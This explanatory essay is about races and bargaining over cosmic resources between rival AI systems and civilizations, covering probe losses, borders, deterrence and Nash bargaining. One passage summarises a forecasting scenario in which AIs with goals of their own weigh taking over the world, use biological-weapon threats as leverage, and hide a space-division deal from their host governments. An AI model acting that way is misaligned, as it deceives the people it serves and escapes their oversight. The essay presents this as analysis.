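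However, Hanson's settlers burn only what they can use before they have to leave. If colonies could use only the starlight that reached them during a 60-year stay, they would consume about six billionths of the light that a star like the Sun emits in its lifetime, or about four trillionths of the energy in the star's mass. Repeating this at every star wouldn't raise either fraction.

The table shows how the two most important assumptions combine when two or more evenly matched rivals compete and spending is as decisive as in Dai's example.

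| | Settlers can use only starlight | Settlers can quickly convert whole stars |
|---|---|---|
| A few very long flights | Negligible loss | Negligible loss |
| Many flights of similar length | Very small loss | Half of everything or more |

Sandberg's conclusion follows from the long flights in the first row. Hanson's model belongs in the second row, but he leaves open how much of each star system the settlers can use. Heavy losses require both many flights and quick conversion, the two conditions Dai set out in his reply. So Hanson and Sandberg could both be right about the race each describes.

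### The facts that would decide it

The distance a probe can fly in one journey determines the number of rounds. In Sandberg's simple model, the risk of failure per unit of distance rises with speed, and the chance of surviving a distance d is e^(−kdγ^δ), where k measures the probe's vulnerability and δ, which is at least 1, measures how strongly speed raises the risk. The characteristic safe distance is 1/(kγ^δ). A sender needs about 3 probes for each arrival at that distance, 20 at three times the distance and 22,000 at ten times. Direct flights therefore need few probes up to a certain range but soon become impractical beyond it.

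Nobody knows where that range lies. Sandberg says estimating k and δ would require fairly specific models of the probe and its surroundings. Under the dust estimate in *Eternity in six hours*, probes can fly directly to the edge of the reachable universe, but they couldn't if there were ten times as many dangerous grains.

Dai's suggested limit of ten times the average distance between galaxies is about 100 million light-years on Ord's figures. Reaching the edge would take about 170 flights of that length, without allowing for the expansion of space. That is easily enough flights for the loss to approach half of everything if settlers could also burn whole galaxies along the way. Better measurements of large dust grains between galaxies would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than further calculations of the energy needed for speed.

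How fast settlers can turn a star into useful energy limits how much they can burn in each round. Starlight is a slow source, since the Sun will convert less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime of about 10 billion years. Dai suggests using small black holes instead, because black holes should convert their mass into radiation as they evaporate, and smaller ones evaporate faster.

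Converting the Sun's mass to energy in a century would release energy at about 150 billion times the Sun's present rate, more than the light of all the stars in the Milky Way. A black hole that evaporates in that time would have a mass of roughly two million tonnes, so the settlers would have to pack the Sun into about 10²¹ of them, and no one knows how to make even one. Radiation this strong would also blow apart any matter held together only by gravity. Known physics doesn't rule out fast conversion by other means. But Sandberg assumes that a mature civilization can freely turn mass into energy, and how quickly it could do so is very uncertain. This hardly affects his conclusion, because his rivals burn so little of the total. In a race with many rounds, the speed of conversion could determine whether the rivals lose a few parts in a trillion or most of the stars.

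Slower conversion might be enough if the rivals had time to wait, but a colony that spent a million years harvesting its star before launching would fall a million years behind a rival that left at once. That delay would be ruinous on Hanson's short flights between neighbouring stars, because a faster probe could not make it up. A faster probe could do so on a flight of a billion light-years, so waiting might be worthwhile there.

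How much the race consumes also depends on whether extra ships win extra territory. If the first probe to land can hold a star against any number of later arrivals, a second or third probe is useful only as a spare. Rivals would compete over speed and launch dates, and once they reached the highest speed their probes could survive, further spending would achieve little. But if ten ships can drive out one, each side has reason to match the other's fleet at every star, and Dai's model describes the race better. Sandberg avoids this problem by assuming that nobody can profitably take resources someone else has already claimed.

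## Borders between territories and what keeps the peace there

If nobody can take a claimed star, the map of territories depends only on who reaches each place first. Suppose one civilization sets out at time t₁ and expands at speed v₁, and another sets out from somewhere else at time t₂ and expands at speed v₂. Ignoring the expansion of space, their frontiers meet wherever

d₁/v₁ + t₁ = d₂/v₂ + t₂,

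where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the two origins.

### The shape of a border

Two civilizations that start together and expand at the same speed meet at a flat border halfway between their origins. If one starts later, the border becomes a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the latecomer. A modest delay doesn't move the border much. If the origins are 100 million light-years apart and both sides expand at 0.9c, a civilization that starts 10 million years late still gets about 45 per cent of the territory far from both origins.

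A difference in speed matters far more, because the faster side eventually gets behind the slower one. Suppose the same two civilizations start at the same time, but one expands at 0.9c and the other at 0.8c. The border is a sphere about 850 million light-years across that encloses the slower side. Its nearest point is 47 million light-years from the slower side's origin, and its farthest is 800 million. On Ord's figures, the sphere holds about one part in 60,000 of the reachable universe.

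This result assumes that the faster side's probes can fly straight through the slower side's territory. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, warns that this assumption overstates how much space fast expanders claim. If the probes have to stop for material, the faster side's frontier must go around the slower side's territory. The far edge of that territory would then be about 4.1 billion light-years from its origin, and its volume would be some 13 times larger than if the probes could fly through. Over such distances the expansion of space would change both figures, but the slower side would still end up surrounded.

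Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, assumes that all advanced civilizations reach the same practical speed limit, so his borders are hyperboloids. He expects these borders to be thin because self-replicating probes can fill a galaxy much faster than they can reach the next one, so two civilizations would rarely share a galaxy. Travelling in short hops would hardly change the borders. In a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, with no hop longer than 60 million light-years, the shortest route to a galaxy was on average only 1.1 per cent longer than a straight line.

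Olson then asks how much a young civilization could still claim if it saw a neighbour beginning to expand and immediately launched its own probes. By the time that light arrives, a neighbour expanding at 0.9c has already covered nine tenths of the distance between them. The table applies his formula to a neighbour 3 billion light-years away and gives volumes in cubes a billion light-years on each side.

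| Speed of both civilizations | Volume the latecomer can claim | Share of what it could claim without a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 860 | 35% |
| 0.75c | 1,350 | 16% |
| 0.9c | 910 | 6% |
| 0.99c | 120 | 0.6% |

Raising the common speed limit helps the latecomer reach more space up to about 0.75c. Above that speed, further increases make the latecomer lose more space to its neighbour's head start than it gains in range. If the latecomer had two such neighbours 90 degrees apart in the sky and the common speed were above about 0.76c, it would run into a border in every direction.

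### Rivals from the same planet

Two AI systems from the same solar system start from almost the same place, so geometry doesn't set a border of this kind between them. If neither could outrun the other, secrecy, failed probes and chance would probably leave their territories intermingled, unless they agreed on a simpler border by treaty.

Intermingled territories would have far more border to guard than contiguous ones. If two systems each had an even chance of winning any given galaxy, about 99.9 per cent of galaxies would have at least one rival-held galaxy among their ten nearest neighbours. If the systems instead split the reachable universe down the middle, only about 0.1 per cent of galaxies would be within 10 million light-years of the border.

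### Meetings with alien civilizations

Both AI systems might also meet civilizations that started elsewhere. In Olson's 2015 model, fast expanders tend to dominate the universe even if they are rare, because the space a civilization claims grows with the cube of its speed. In one of his scenarios, some civilizations expand at 50% of the speed of light, while others expand at 1% but appear 100,000 times as often. Multiplying relative frequency by speed cubed gives 0.125 for the fast group and 0.1 for the slow one, so the two are about equally important.

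Sandberg advises a civilization that expects such competitors to concentrate on targets at a distance of around λ^(−1/3), where λ is the number of civilizations per unit of volume. Nearer regions contain few resources, and others will probably have claimed the more distant ones already. The typical distance to the nearest civilization is about 0.55 × λ^(−1/3). When the density of civilizations is completely unknown, his rule gives equal priority to each tenfold range of distance, so targets between 10 and 100 million light-years away get as much effort as those between 100 million and a billion.

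Astronomers have seen no expanding civilizations, which is some evidence about their density. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, models 81 scenarios and finds that in nearly all of them the closest visible civilization would be at least 250 million light-years away. If civilizations expand at 0.9c, the expected number in view is less than one, however far astronomers look, because a frontier moving that fast arrives soon after its light.

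*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when expanding civilizations meet. In its model, "grabby" aliens all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent newcomers like us from appearing there, and stop when they meet each other. The argument starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. If advanced life has to pass through n very unlikely steps, its chance of appearing on a planet within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. For n = 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. Many small stars will far outlast the Sun, so most advanced life should appear long after today.

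Hanson and colleagues suggest that humanity is early because no one can arise in an empty region once grabby civilizations fill the universe. They fit their model to the number of hard steps that Earth's history suggests, the assumption that today is a typical date for such a civilization to start, and the lack of visible alien territory, which implies very fast expansion. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

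On these estimates, rivals from Earth would have much less to divide. Even 30 million galaxies is only about 1 in 700 of the 20 billion within reach. Delay would also lose a larger share of the territory. If the border were a billion light-years away, each year's delay would move it inwards by about half a light-year and lose 1.5 billionths of the territory, roughly seven times the loss Ord calculates for an empty universe. Waiting a thousand years would still lose less than two parts in a million.

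The model relies heavily on the hard-steps theory and on treating one planet's date as representative. It also assumes that people could see any alien territory. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machine civilizations might expand without obvious signs, so an apparently empty sky would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues also consider this possibility, and say that the aliens might then be expanding more slowly and that astronomers could look for faint borders, visible as long circular arcs across the sky.

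The grabby aliens model doesn't explain why civilizations stop expanding when they meet. Sandberg and Olson make similar assumptions about peaceful borders, but only Sandberg offers a mechanism that would enforce the peace.

### Destroying what an invader wants

In Sandberg's account, owners deter invaders by threatening to destroy their own resources before the invaders can take them. He considers this threat credible for any civilization that can convert matter into energy. Suppose an invader would have to spend a tenth of a star's value to seize it. If the defender burns the star first, the invader gains nothing and loses what it spent. The defender loses the star, but it would have lost it anyway. An invader that only wants resources therefore has no reason to attack.

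This requires the defender to destroy the resources quickly. The Sun emits enough energy in a week to scatter a planet the size of Earth, so a defender with a mature energy supply could plausibly deny an invader its planets and factories. But scattering the Sun itself would take as much energy as it emits in tens of millions of years. To deny an invader a whole star, the defender would need the fast conversion of matter that could also make a race very wasteful. If conversion is slow, a race burns fewer resources, but an invader has a better chance of capturing a star intact.

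An invader could also demand only part of the territory. A defender that cares about resources would rather give up a tenth of a star system than destroy all of it, and it would face the same choice at the next demand. It could deter such demands by committing in advance to burn everything at the first intrusion. An AI might make this commitment more convincingly than a human government could, if its rival could inspect how it works, but a false alarm would then lead it to destroy the whole system.

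A scorched-earth defense, in which the defender destroys its own resources, gives no protection against an attacker that wants to deny those resources to its rival. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, give the example of a negative utilitarian civilization, which cares only about reducing suffering, meeting one that plans to maintain a great deal of suffering. The first would welcome the second's destruction of its own resources. The same goes for an AI that wants to end up ahead of its rival rather than own as much as possible, since using up one galaxy to make the rival burn three would improve its lead by two.

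### Surprise and retaliation

Even a defender facing an ordinary thief needs time to carry out its threat. An attack from a star four light-years away at γ = 10 arrives about a week after the light from its launch. At γ = 100, the defender has less than two hours' warning. If the attacker hides the launch, the defender may get no warning.

An attacker that wants to seize resources has to slow down when it arrives, which requires a much heavier craft and may reveal its approach. One that only wants to destroy can skip this step. At γ = 10, that cuts the launch mass to about a twentieth of what a craft would need to slow down with even an ideal rocket, and each kilogram would strike with the energy of roughly 190 million tonnes of TNT. Surprise is therefore most useful to attackers bent on destruction, which scorched earth doesn't deter.

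A threat of retaliation could deter some of these attackers. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) compares conflict between civilizations with the Cold War, when fear of a nuclear response was a major reason neither side struck first. That fear depended on weapons that could survive a surprise attack, especially on submarines. The paper argues that mutual destruction may be a more credible threat in space, since an avenger would have fewer psychological inhibitions and wouldn't damage its own environment.

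A civilization with thousands of settled stars could keep weapons at many of them, so an attacker would have to destroy them all almost simultaneously to prevent retaliation. But the threat of retaliation deters only an attacker that values something within the victim's reach, and the victim has to know who attacked. Identifying the attacker is easy when there are only two rivals, but a civilization with a dozen neighbours might not be able to tell which of them launched a fast projectile, and one neighbour might attack in the hope that another would be blamed.

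### The advantage of fighting at home

A territory is defence-dominant if holding it takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Sandberg and colleagues think distance favours defence, because a defender can use all the local material while an attacker has only what it can transport. They also expect large, mature civilizations to be evenly matched where they meet. Their technology would be similar, and neither could quickly bring most of its empire to the border, since each could call on help only from settlements that a message had time to reach. The two could fight, keep to the border or, if their goals were compatible, merge.

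A small territory inside a larger one is more exposed, like the slower civilization in the sphere described above. The larger side's call for help spreads outwards at the speed of light, so reinforcements can come from an ever larger shell of surrounding territory, and the rate at which they arrive grows with the square of time. Sandberg and colleagues model this using Lanchester's square law, in which each side's losses are proportional to the size of the other side's forces.

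If the defenders' strength is proportional to the volume of their territory, a territory of radius r should hold out for a time proportional to r^(3/2). The total force an attacker must send grows with the cube of this time, and so with r^(9/2). The paper gives exponents of 2/3 and 2 instead, apparently because of an inverted fraction. The territory's value is proportional to r³, so doubling the radius makes it 8 times as valuable, but conquering it takes about 23 times the force. Large enclaves would therefore be much safer than small ones, whereas the printed exponents would make the larger enclave the more attractive target.

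These results provide little information about actual weapons. Sandberg and colleagues admit that it is hard to judge whether a civilization could keep control of its territory, although the technology for long-range expansion should also allow it to build very large local stockpiles. Forethought likewise treats defence dominance as a condition under which each star or galaxy could govern itself without much fear of conquest. Without it, help would arrive far too late, because nearby galaxies might need millions of years to learn of an attack and respond.

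### Weapons that could ruin whole regions

Some possible dangers would cross any border, however well defended. Forethought cites Jordan Stone's catalogue of ways one reckless or omnicidal civilization could destroy everyone it can reach, though the science behind them is uncertain. Forethought gives the example of false vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if something pushed a small region into a lower one, the change could spread outwards in a bubble at the speed of light, destroying all particles inside it.

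No one outside the bubble could see it coming, since light from it would arrive no earlier than the bubble. Victims couldn't retaliate, and stockpiles would be useless. If such a weapon were possible, the owner of a single star could threaten an opponent who owned a million galaxies. The threat might discourage attacks on weak neighbours, but it would also let those neighbours extort concessions, and everyone's survival would depend on nobody ever using the weapon.

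The danger grows with the number of independent actors. Forethought considers failure statistically inevitable across billions of galaxies, each with millions of slowly diverging star systems. If each of 10¹⁵ such systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering a disaster, the expected number of disasters would be 1,000. Forethought proposes local policing to prevent attempts to trigger one. The calculation is less alarming for two AI systems whose copies keep exactly the same goals, because their settlements wouldn't make independent choices. But a single design flaw could then appear in every copy.

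### The cost of guarding a border

If neither trust nor conquest is possible, neighbours may settle into a standoff, a lasting state in which they don't attack but keep spending resources to deter attack. Guarding a territory could take few resources. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving automated systems in charge of it while its owners are inactive. They cite a proof that a system can have some chance of surviving forever if it keeps adding backups, even very slowly.

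Guarding a territory against an equally advanced rival would take more than a few long-lived sentries, but the territory could supply a great deal of energy for its defence. Guards could consume up to one part in 10¹³ of its mass-energy each year and use no more than 1 per cent over 100 billion years. The Sun radiates about 0.7 parts in 10¹³ of its mass-energy a year, so guards could use all its light and stay within that limit. This would be a heavy burden only for owners who couldn't get energy from matter in any other way, since it would leave them with none.

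A rival that builds more weapons can increase the resources needed to guard a border. If safety depends on having about as much force as a neighbour, each side has to match the other's increases, as in Dai's contest model, and the standoff could consume far more resources than a fixed guard would. A strong advantage for defenders would limit this arms race, because a small force could then hold off a much larger one.

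Fear of attack may also make owners use their resources too soon. A system that expects to lose a galaxy next century has little reason to save it for later. How much this wastes depends on how valuable it is to wait.

### How much early use would waste

The factor of 10³⁰ for saving resources until the distant future comes from Sandberg and colleagues. They call this strategy aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and suggest that it could explain why we see no aliens. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit by releasing heat at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid this for many operations by making them reversible, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 kelvins. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below a final floor of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins,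 and the same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

By this reasoning, the mass-energy of Earth alone could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. The paper describes a temperature of 10⁻⁸ kelvins as more realistic, which would lower the gain in computation to a factor of about 300 million.

Even a small risk of attack would undermine this plan to save energy. The value of stored energy grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 20 billion years on its way to the factor of 10³⁰. Waiting therefore increases an owner's expected total only while its chance of losing the energy is below about one in 20 billion per year. A standoff would have to be extraordinarily stable to keep the risk that low. If the argument for waiting were correct, the largest loss from an unsafe border would come from owners using their energy early instead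 of saving it.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a computer doesn't have to release its waste heat into the background radiation. The universe today is full of matter far from equilibrium, such as hot stars beside cold gas. An engine running between a hot and a cold body can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting disorder, or entropy, into the colder body until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the matter was from equilibrium at the start, not on the background temperature.

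Under this argument, until a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to equilibrium, it gains nothing by waiting. The cooling background then gives it another reason to expand. Even cold, inert material could be made into containers that trap some of the background radiation, providing another place to put entropy. Sandberg and colleagues' argument favours patience once the territory is secure, but the reply favours taking as much matter as possible before anyone else does.

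The reply is convincing on the main point, because a computer doesn't have to use the background radiation as its only heat sink. Sandberg confirmed that the reply summarized his argument fairly. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model is crude and that a finite supply of background radiation might invalidate both analyses. Even so, the factor of 10³⁰ shouldn't be treated as the general penalty for early use, as Sandberg treated it in his 2018 report on space races, a year before the reply appeared.

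Hurried use could still be wasteful. Bennett and colleagues accept that a civilization loses some of any later bonus if it irreversibly dumps heat into the background while the background is still warm, as rockets, weapons and guards normally would. They also note that computers produce entropy through a kind of friction, in an amount per operation that is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. If fear of attack made a system perform each operation a thousand times faster, friction would produce a thousand times as much entropy per operation. Forcing owners to hurry could therefore waste much more than making them start early.

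### Separation by cosmic expansion

Guards between clusters of galaxies will become unnecessary once the expansion of space cuts the clusters off from each other. Ord estimated this would take roughly 150 billion years, while Sandberg and colleagues cite about 100 billion for the Local Group and 120 billion for typical clusters. They describe the growing gaps as moats and suggest that a civilization worried about invasion would value them.

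As the universe expands, distant rivals become harmless first. Under the standard cosmological model, a system a billion light-years away will lose its ability to attack after about 50 billion years. This takes about 90 billion years for a system 100 million light-years away and about 130 billion for one 10 million light-years away, as long as gravity doesn't bind the system to its target. The same limits apply to a bubble of vacuum decay, since it can't travel faster than light. If dark energy thins out in the future, as in one model that fits recent survey data, expansion might never put rivals out of each other's reach.

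The expansion of space will eventually carry galaxy clusters out of each other's reach, so two AI systems that each held whole clusters would need to guard their borders for only about 100 billion years. Expansion doesn't separate rivals within the same cluster. If the two systems had split every galaxy between them, they could remain within reach of each other until the galaxies broke up, which Sandberg and colleagues expect to take about 10¹⁹ years, or 100 million times as long.

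## Bargaining over a division of the reachable universe

If two AI systems agree how to divide the galaxy clusters between them before launching, they can avoid guarding a border inside every galaxy. An agreement would also save the resources they would have burned in a race, and they could share these so that both are better off than if they had raced.

### How the alternative sets the shares

In Dai's two-player contest, a race leaves each player with 0.75 of a galaxy, and a peaceful split leaves each with 1. Neither would accept less than the 0.75 it expects from racing, which leaves 0.5 of a galaxy to bargain over. The mathematician John Nash argued in 1950 that two rational bargainers would choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. If both value galaxies in proportion to their number, this means splitting the 0.5 equally.

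The table applies Nash's rule to three versions of the contest. In the last one, whichever player spends more takes the entire second galaxy, and the richer player sees its rival's spending before choosing its own.

| Starting shares of the first galaxy | Result of a race | Saved by a deal | Result of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.37 and 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.53 and 0.47 |
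| 0.9 and 0.1, higher spender takes all | 1.90 and 0.10 | 0 | 1.90 and 0.10 |

In the second version, the poorer player starts with a tenth of the first galaxy and ends up with nearly a quarter of both, partly because it can make its rival use up resources in the race. In the third version it can't, so it concedes the second galaxy, and a deal would save no resources for the two to share. In Sandberg's transparent race, a system with 49 per cent of the solar system would likewise be unable to insist on a share of anything further out.

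A weaker side can expect a larger share if the outcome is uncertain. Suppose it has a one in five chance of winning everything, perhaps because it can keep its targets secret. A guaranteed fifth is worth at least as much to it as that chance, and more if each extra galaxy matters less to it than the last. But the two sides have to bind themselves before anyone knows who will win, since the winner would have no reason to hand over a fifth afterwards. Some writers on AI policy suggest, on the same grounds, that the United States and China make a deal before either has superintelligence.

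Uncertainty about who would win a race can also prevent a deal. If each of two systems believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 60 per cent of whatever a race would leave. A deal can give both that much only if the race would waste at least a sixth of everything. In Dai's original example a deal is still possible, because the race wastes a quarter. If racing wastes as little as Sandberg calculates, overconfidence of one part in a million could stop two systems from agreeing. So the less a race would waste, the harder a deal may be to reach. AI systems might narrow the disagreement by showing each other evidence of their strength, but a weaker system that relied on secrecy would be reluctant to do so.

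Nash's bargaining rule gives less to a side that is easily satisfied, because that side is less willing to risk ending up with nothing for a larger share. Suppose neither side gets anything without a deal, and x galaxies are worth x to one side and √x to the other. The first side gets two thirds of the galaxies and the second gets one third.

Differences in goals can also create gains unrelated to racing. Suppose an impatient system values the near half of a territory at 80 points and the far half at 20, while a patient system does the reverse. Both get 50 points if they split each half equally, but 80 if each takes the half it prefers.

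### What threats can win

Dai objects that some parties could threaten something much worse than an ordinary race, the only alternative to a deal considered so far. He was arguing against strategy-stealing, the claim that an actor with any goals can keep its share of resources by copying its rivals' growth strategy. Greenblatt expected rivals to negotiate easily, partly because he thinks few of them would have locust-like values. Dai replied that easy negotiation doesn't make the terms fair, because a party that can credibly threaten to ruin everything, or to risk doing so, gains a large advantage over a cautious or altruistic one that can't.

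Suppose two systems would otherwise split everything equally. One announces that unless it gets more, it will do something that has a probability p of destroying the whole prize. If the other refuses, it can expect (1 − p)/2 on average. It does better by accepting any share larger than that, so the first system can demand almost

(1 + p)/2.

With a 10 per cent risk of ruin, one side can demand 55 per cent of everything from a cautious rival, and with a 50 per cent risk it can demand 75 per cent. The cautious side would concede even more if it thought ruin was worse than getting nothing, for example because billions of people would die.

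If the cautious side gives in, neither side burns any resources. No other division would make both sides better off, so the outcome is efficient in the usual economic sense. But the cautious side loses up to a quarter of the reachable universe, and it can't make the same threat as its rival because everyone knows it wouldn't carry it out.

One reply is that a threatener that wants resources would also hurt itself. With p = 0.5, carrying out the threat would cut its own expected share from 50 to 25 per cent, so its rival might doubt the threat and refuse. An AI could make its threat more believable by letting its rival inspect its workings. However, the cautious side could show the same way that it would refuse every threat, and a threatener that saw this in time would gain nothing by making one. Each side would then want to commit first. If both committed before seeing the other's commitment,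 they could end up with the disaster neither wanted. It is also hard to define a threat, since even "give me half or I'll race you" is one.

The size of the advantage also depends on how much a threatener can destroy. If vacuum decay is possible, the owner of one star could put everything at risk. If it isn't, and the worst a system can do is burn its own holdings and start a race, the threatened losses would be a tiny part of the prize on Sandberg's figures. Dai's objection is therefore strongest if the parties bargain while they all still live in one solar system, where ordinary weapons could destroy most of what anyone has.

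### A settlement between three AIs

A scenario that a researcher wrote in early 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ends with three AIs negotiating a division of space. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have goals of their own, while Elara-3 serves the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets the rights to 50 per cent of space and Agent-4 gets 25 per cent. Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 per cent for the countries it serves. It also keeps Earth, which the other two care little about.

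Agent-4 and Deep-2 together win three quarters of space, although they are the weaker side. They would probably lose an all-out war, and shortly before the talks they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. But they have access to conventional and biological weapons and are willing to use them. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and it would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. Dai's objection would predict much the same result. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is far stronger than any country that hosts Agent-4.

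If the other 90 per cent was Elara-3's chance of winning everything, it gave up an expected 90 per cent of space for a guaranteed 25 per cent. A system that valued space in proportion to its size would do this only if it thought war would be at least as bad as losing 65 per cent of the reachable universe.

The scenario's author says it is hard to predict whether such a deal would hold, and chose the version in which it does largely because that version was easier to work out. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1, an AI that the three parties design together to enforce their agreement, and one in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many countries, but ran into problems with both. *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, has a similar ending that involves a deal with a Chinese AI. Consensus-1 comes from that earlier scenario, so the resemblance is weak evidence that real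 AI systems would settle this way.

Most people in the scenario never learn about the bargain. Elara-3 tells the White House, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host countries only about an arms control treaty. Those two systems took part in dividing up space without consulting the people they are supposed to work for.

### Percentages, directions and galaxies

Two systems that agree on a split of 25 and 75 per cent still have to decide whether to measure it in stars, mass, volume or galaxies, each of which would give a different division. A percentage split works well when the value of the territory is uncertain, provided it applies to everything the two sides find, because they then share any surprise in proportion. The simplest way to do this would be to divide every galaxy 25 to 75, which would also give both sides the same mix of near and distant territory. But they would then share a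 border in every galaxy, and the expansion of space wouldn't separate them there.

Dividing the sky by direction avoids most of these problems. Each system takes a cone of space with its tip at the solar system. A cone that reaches 60 degrees from its central line covers a quarter of the sky, so it contains about a quarter of everything at every distance. Probes that fly straight outwards never cross another system's territory. Two equal systems would need only one flat border, with very few galaxies near it.

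This works because the universe looks much the same in every direction on the largest scales, though the neighbourhood of the Sun does not. The Sun is about 26,000 light-years from the centre of the Milky Way, so a border at right angles to the line between them would leave most of the galaxy's stars on one side. The two systems could turn the border until it passed through the centre, or make a separate deal for the Milky Way, which is a negligible part of the total.

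Surprises that come from one direction are a bigger problem. If an expanding alien civilization is already approaching from one side, the system that owns that part of the sky could lose most of its share while the other loses little. Dividing the sky into 100 narrow slices and assigning them alternately to the two systems would spread the risk but create many more borders.

The rivals could divide the universe by whole galaxies or clusters, which are bordered by empty space. These vary greatly in mass, and astronomers see the distant ones as they were billions of years ago, so nobody can value them accurately in advance. One system could sort them into two lists and let the other choose a list. Each can then secure what it considers half of the value, even if they disagree about what makes a galaxy valuable. The system that makes the lists has the advantage if it knows its rival's preferences,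 because it can put just enough of what its rival wants on one list and keep the rest. If it doesn't know them, the safe course is to make the lists equally good by its own standards, and the other system can then get what it considers more than half of the value by choosing the list it prefers.

The two sides could also draw lots. If a coin toss decided the owner of each of 20 billion galaxies, each side would typically end up within about 70,000 of its expected 10 billion. However, nearly every galaxy would then have a neighbour owned by the other side. If they drew lots for 1,000 large blocks of equal value instead, they would have far fewer borders, but each side's share would typically differ from half by 1.6 percentage points, or about 300 million galaxies.

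A bargain can also restrict what owners do with their share. A system that cares about suffering might demand a larger share, or refuse to deal at all, if its rival planned to simulate torture in the other half of the universe. The rival could get better terms by giving up the right to run such simulations and accepting inspections. Participants in the debate over who might own galaxies have proposed dividing space into slices, like a pizza, and banning torture simulations and the triggering of vacuum decay in every slice.

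### Claims released in stages

Rivals don't have to divide everything at once. *AI 2040*, a plan published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends that humanity delay superintelligence until 2040. According to one critic, the plan's supplement on space governance raises the possibility of distributing 10 per cent of resources immediately, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium and so on.

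Short delays would lose very little. On Ord's estimate, waiting a century loses about 2 parts in 100 million of the reachable universe, and waiting a millennium loses ten times as much. But if each release date were ten times as far away as the last, the tenth would come after 10 billion years, when cosmic expansion would have put most of that territory out of reach. The intervals would have to stop growing long before then.

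Waiting helps most when the parties are unsure what the resources are worth. By the later rounds, they would know more about dust, dark energy, alien neighbours and their own goals. They could also correct mistakes made in the early rounds. Forethought similarly suggests it may be worth delaying expansion until technology is nearly mature, when it will be clearer which dangers the rules must prevent.

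Temporary terms can also make a deal easier to accept. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* cites Intelsat, an international organization for communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

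The critic of the plan suggests releasing space by distance instead. Everything within 1,000 light-years would get an owner now, and later competitions or civic processes would assign each further 1,000-light-year shell. At the density Sandberg uses for nearby space, the first release would include at most 17 million stars, or about 2 in every 10¹⁵ within reach, so it would decide little beyond who gets an early start. Assigning everything out to the edge of the reachable universe would take more than 16 million rounds unless the shells grew thicker.

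In any staged division, power may shift between rounds, and a system that does well in the first round might use its winnings to dictate the second. The parties could prevent this by fixing everyone's percentage at the start and leaving only the choice of territory for later. If they instead gave each individual an equal share in every round, as one might among humans, a system could gain by copying itself. A commenter raised this problem, and the critic replied that the rules could count all copies of one entity as a single claimant.

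### Would anyone honour the claims?

The AI 2040 supplement, which deals with property for people as well as AIs, warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they will spend the rapid development of superintelligence competing for that power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. In the plan's epilogue, many people receive claims to space and may sell them. The supplement considers a waiting period before they can sell, but calls even this somewhat paternalistic. The epilogue also describes setting aside 10 per cent of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement suggests protecting all these claims by having every probe carry an AI that stops its colony from seizing what belongs to others.

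In January 2026, some sceptics argued that human claims to galaxies would be worthless. Property rights last only while someone powerful enough enforces them, they reasoned, and a superintelligent AI would be more powerful than the governments and courts that enforce them today. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold because they were stronger. Even an AI that respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign everything away.

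Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied that AIs might keep following the rules their developers gave them, including obeying national laws. Policy-makers would then have little time or reason to replace existing institutions, and money could keep its value. He defends this as one possibility among many. Others find it conceivable that people will own galaxies but doubt that today's shareholders will, because the few people who control the AI could more naturally divide the gains equally among themselves.

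The sceptics' argument is much weaker against a bargain made only among AIs. They accept that several AIs might respect each other's property, just as countries observe international law because this often serves them better than war, but they expect humans to be left out. The argument still applies to any AI that later becomes much weaker than the others. If one system accepted a quarter of the reachable universe and then fell far behind in technology, its rivals would have as little reason to respect its claim as a human's, unless taking its territory would still take more resources than it was worth.

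A commenter defends property by pointing to animals, which often respect each other's territories without courts. In a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith, animals that defend what they already hold and retreat from what others hold do better than those that always fight or always retreat. If a territory is worth 10 and the loser of a fight suffers injuries worth 20, an intruder with an even chance of winning would lose 5 on average by fighting, so it should retreat. If the territory were worth 30, the intruder would gain 5 on average, and the convention would break down. Among AIs, such a convention could be stable where defenders in space have the advantage over attackers, but not where a single successful attack could win a rival's whole share.

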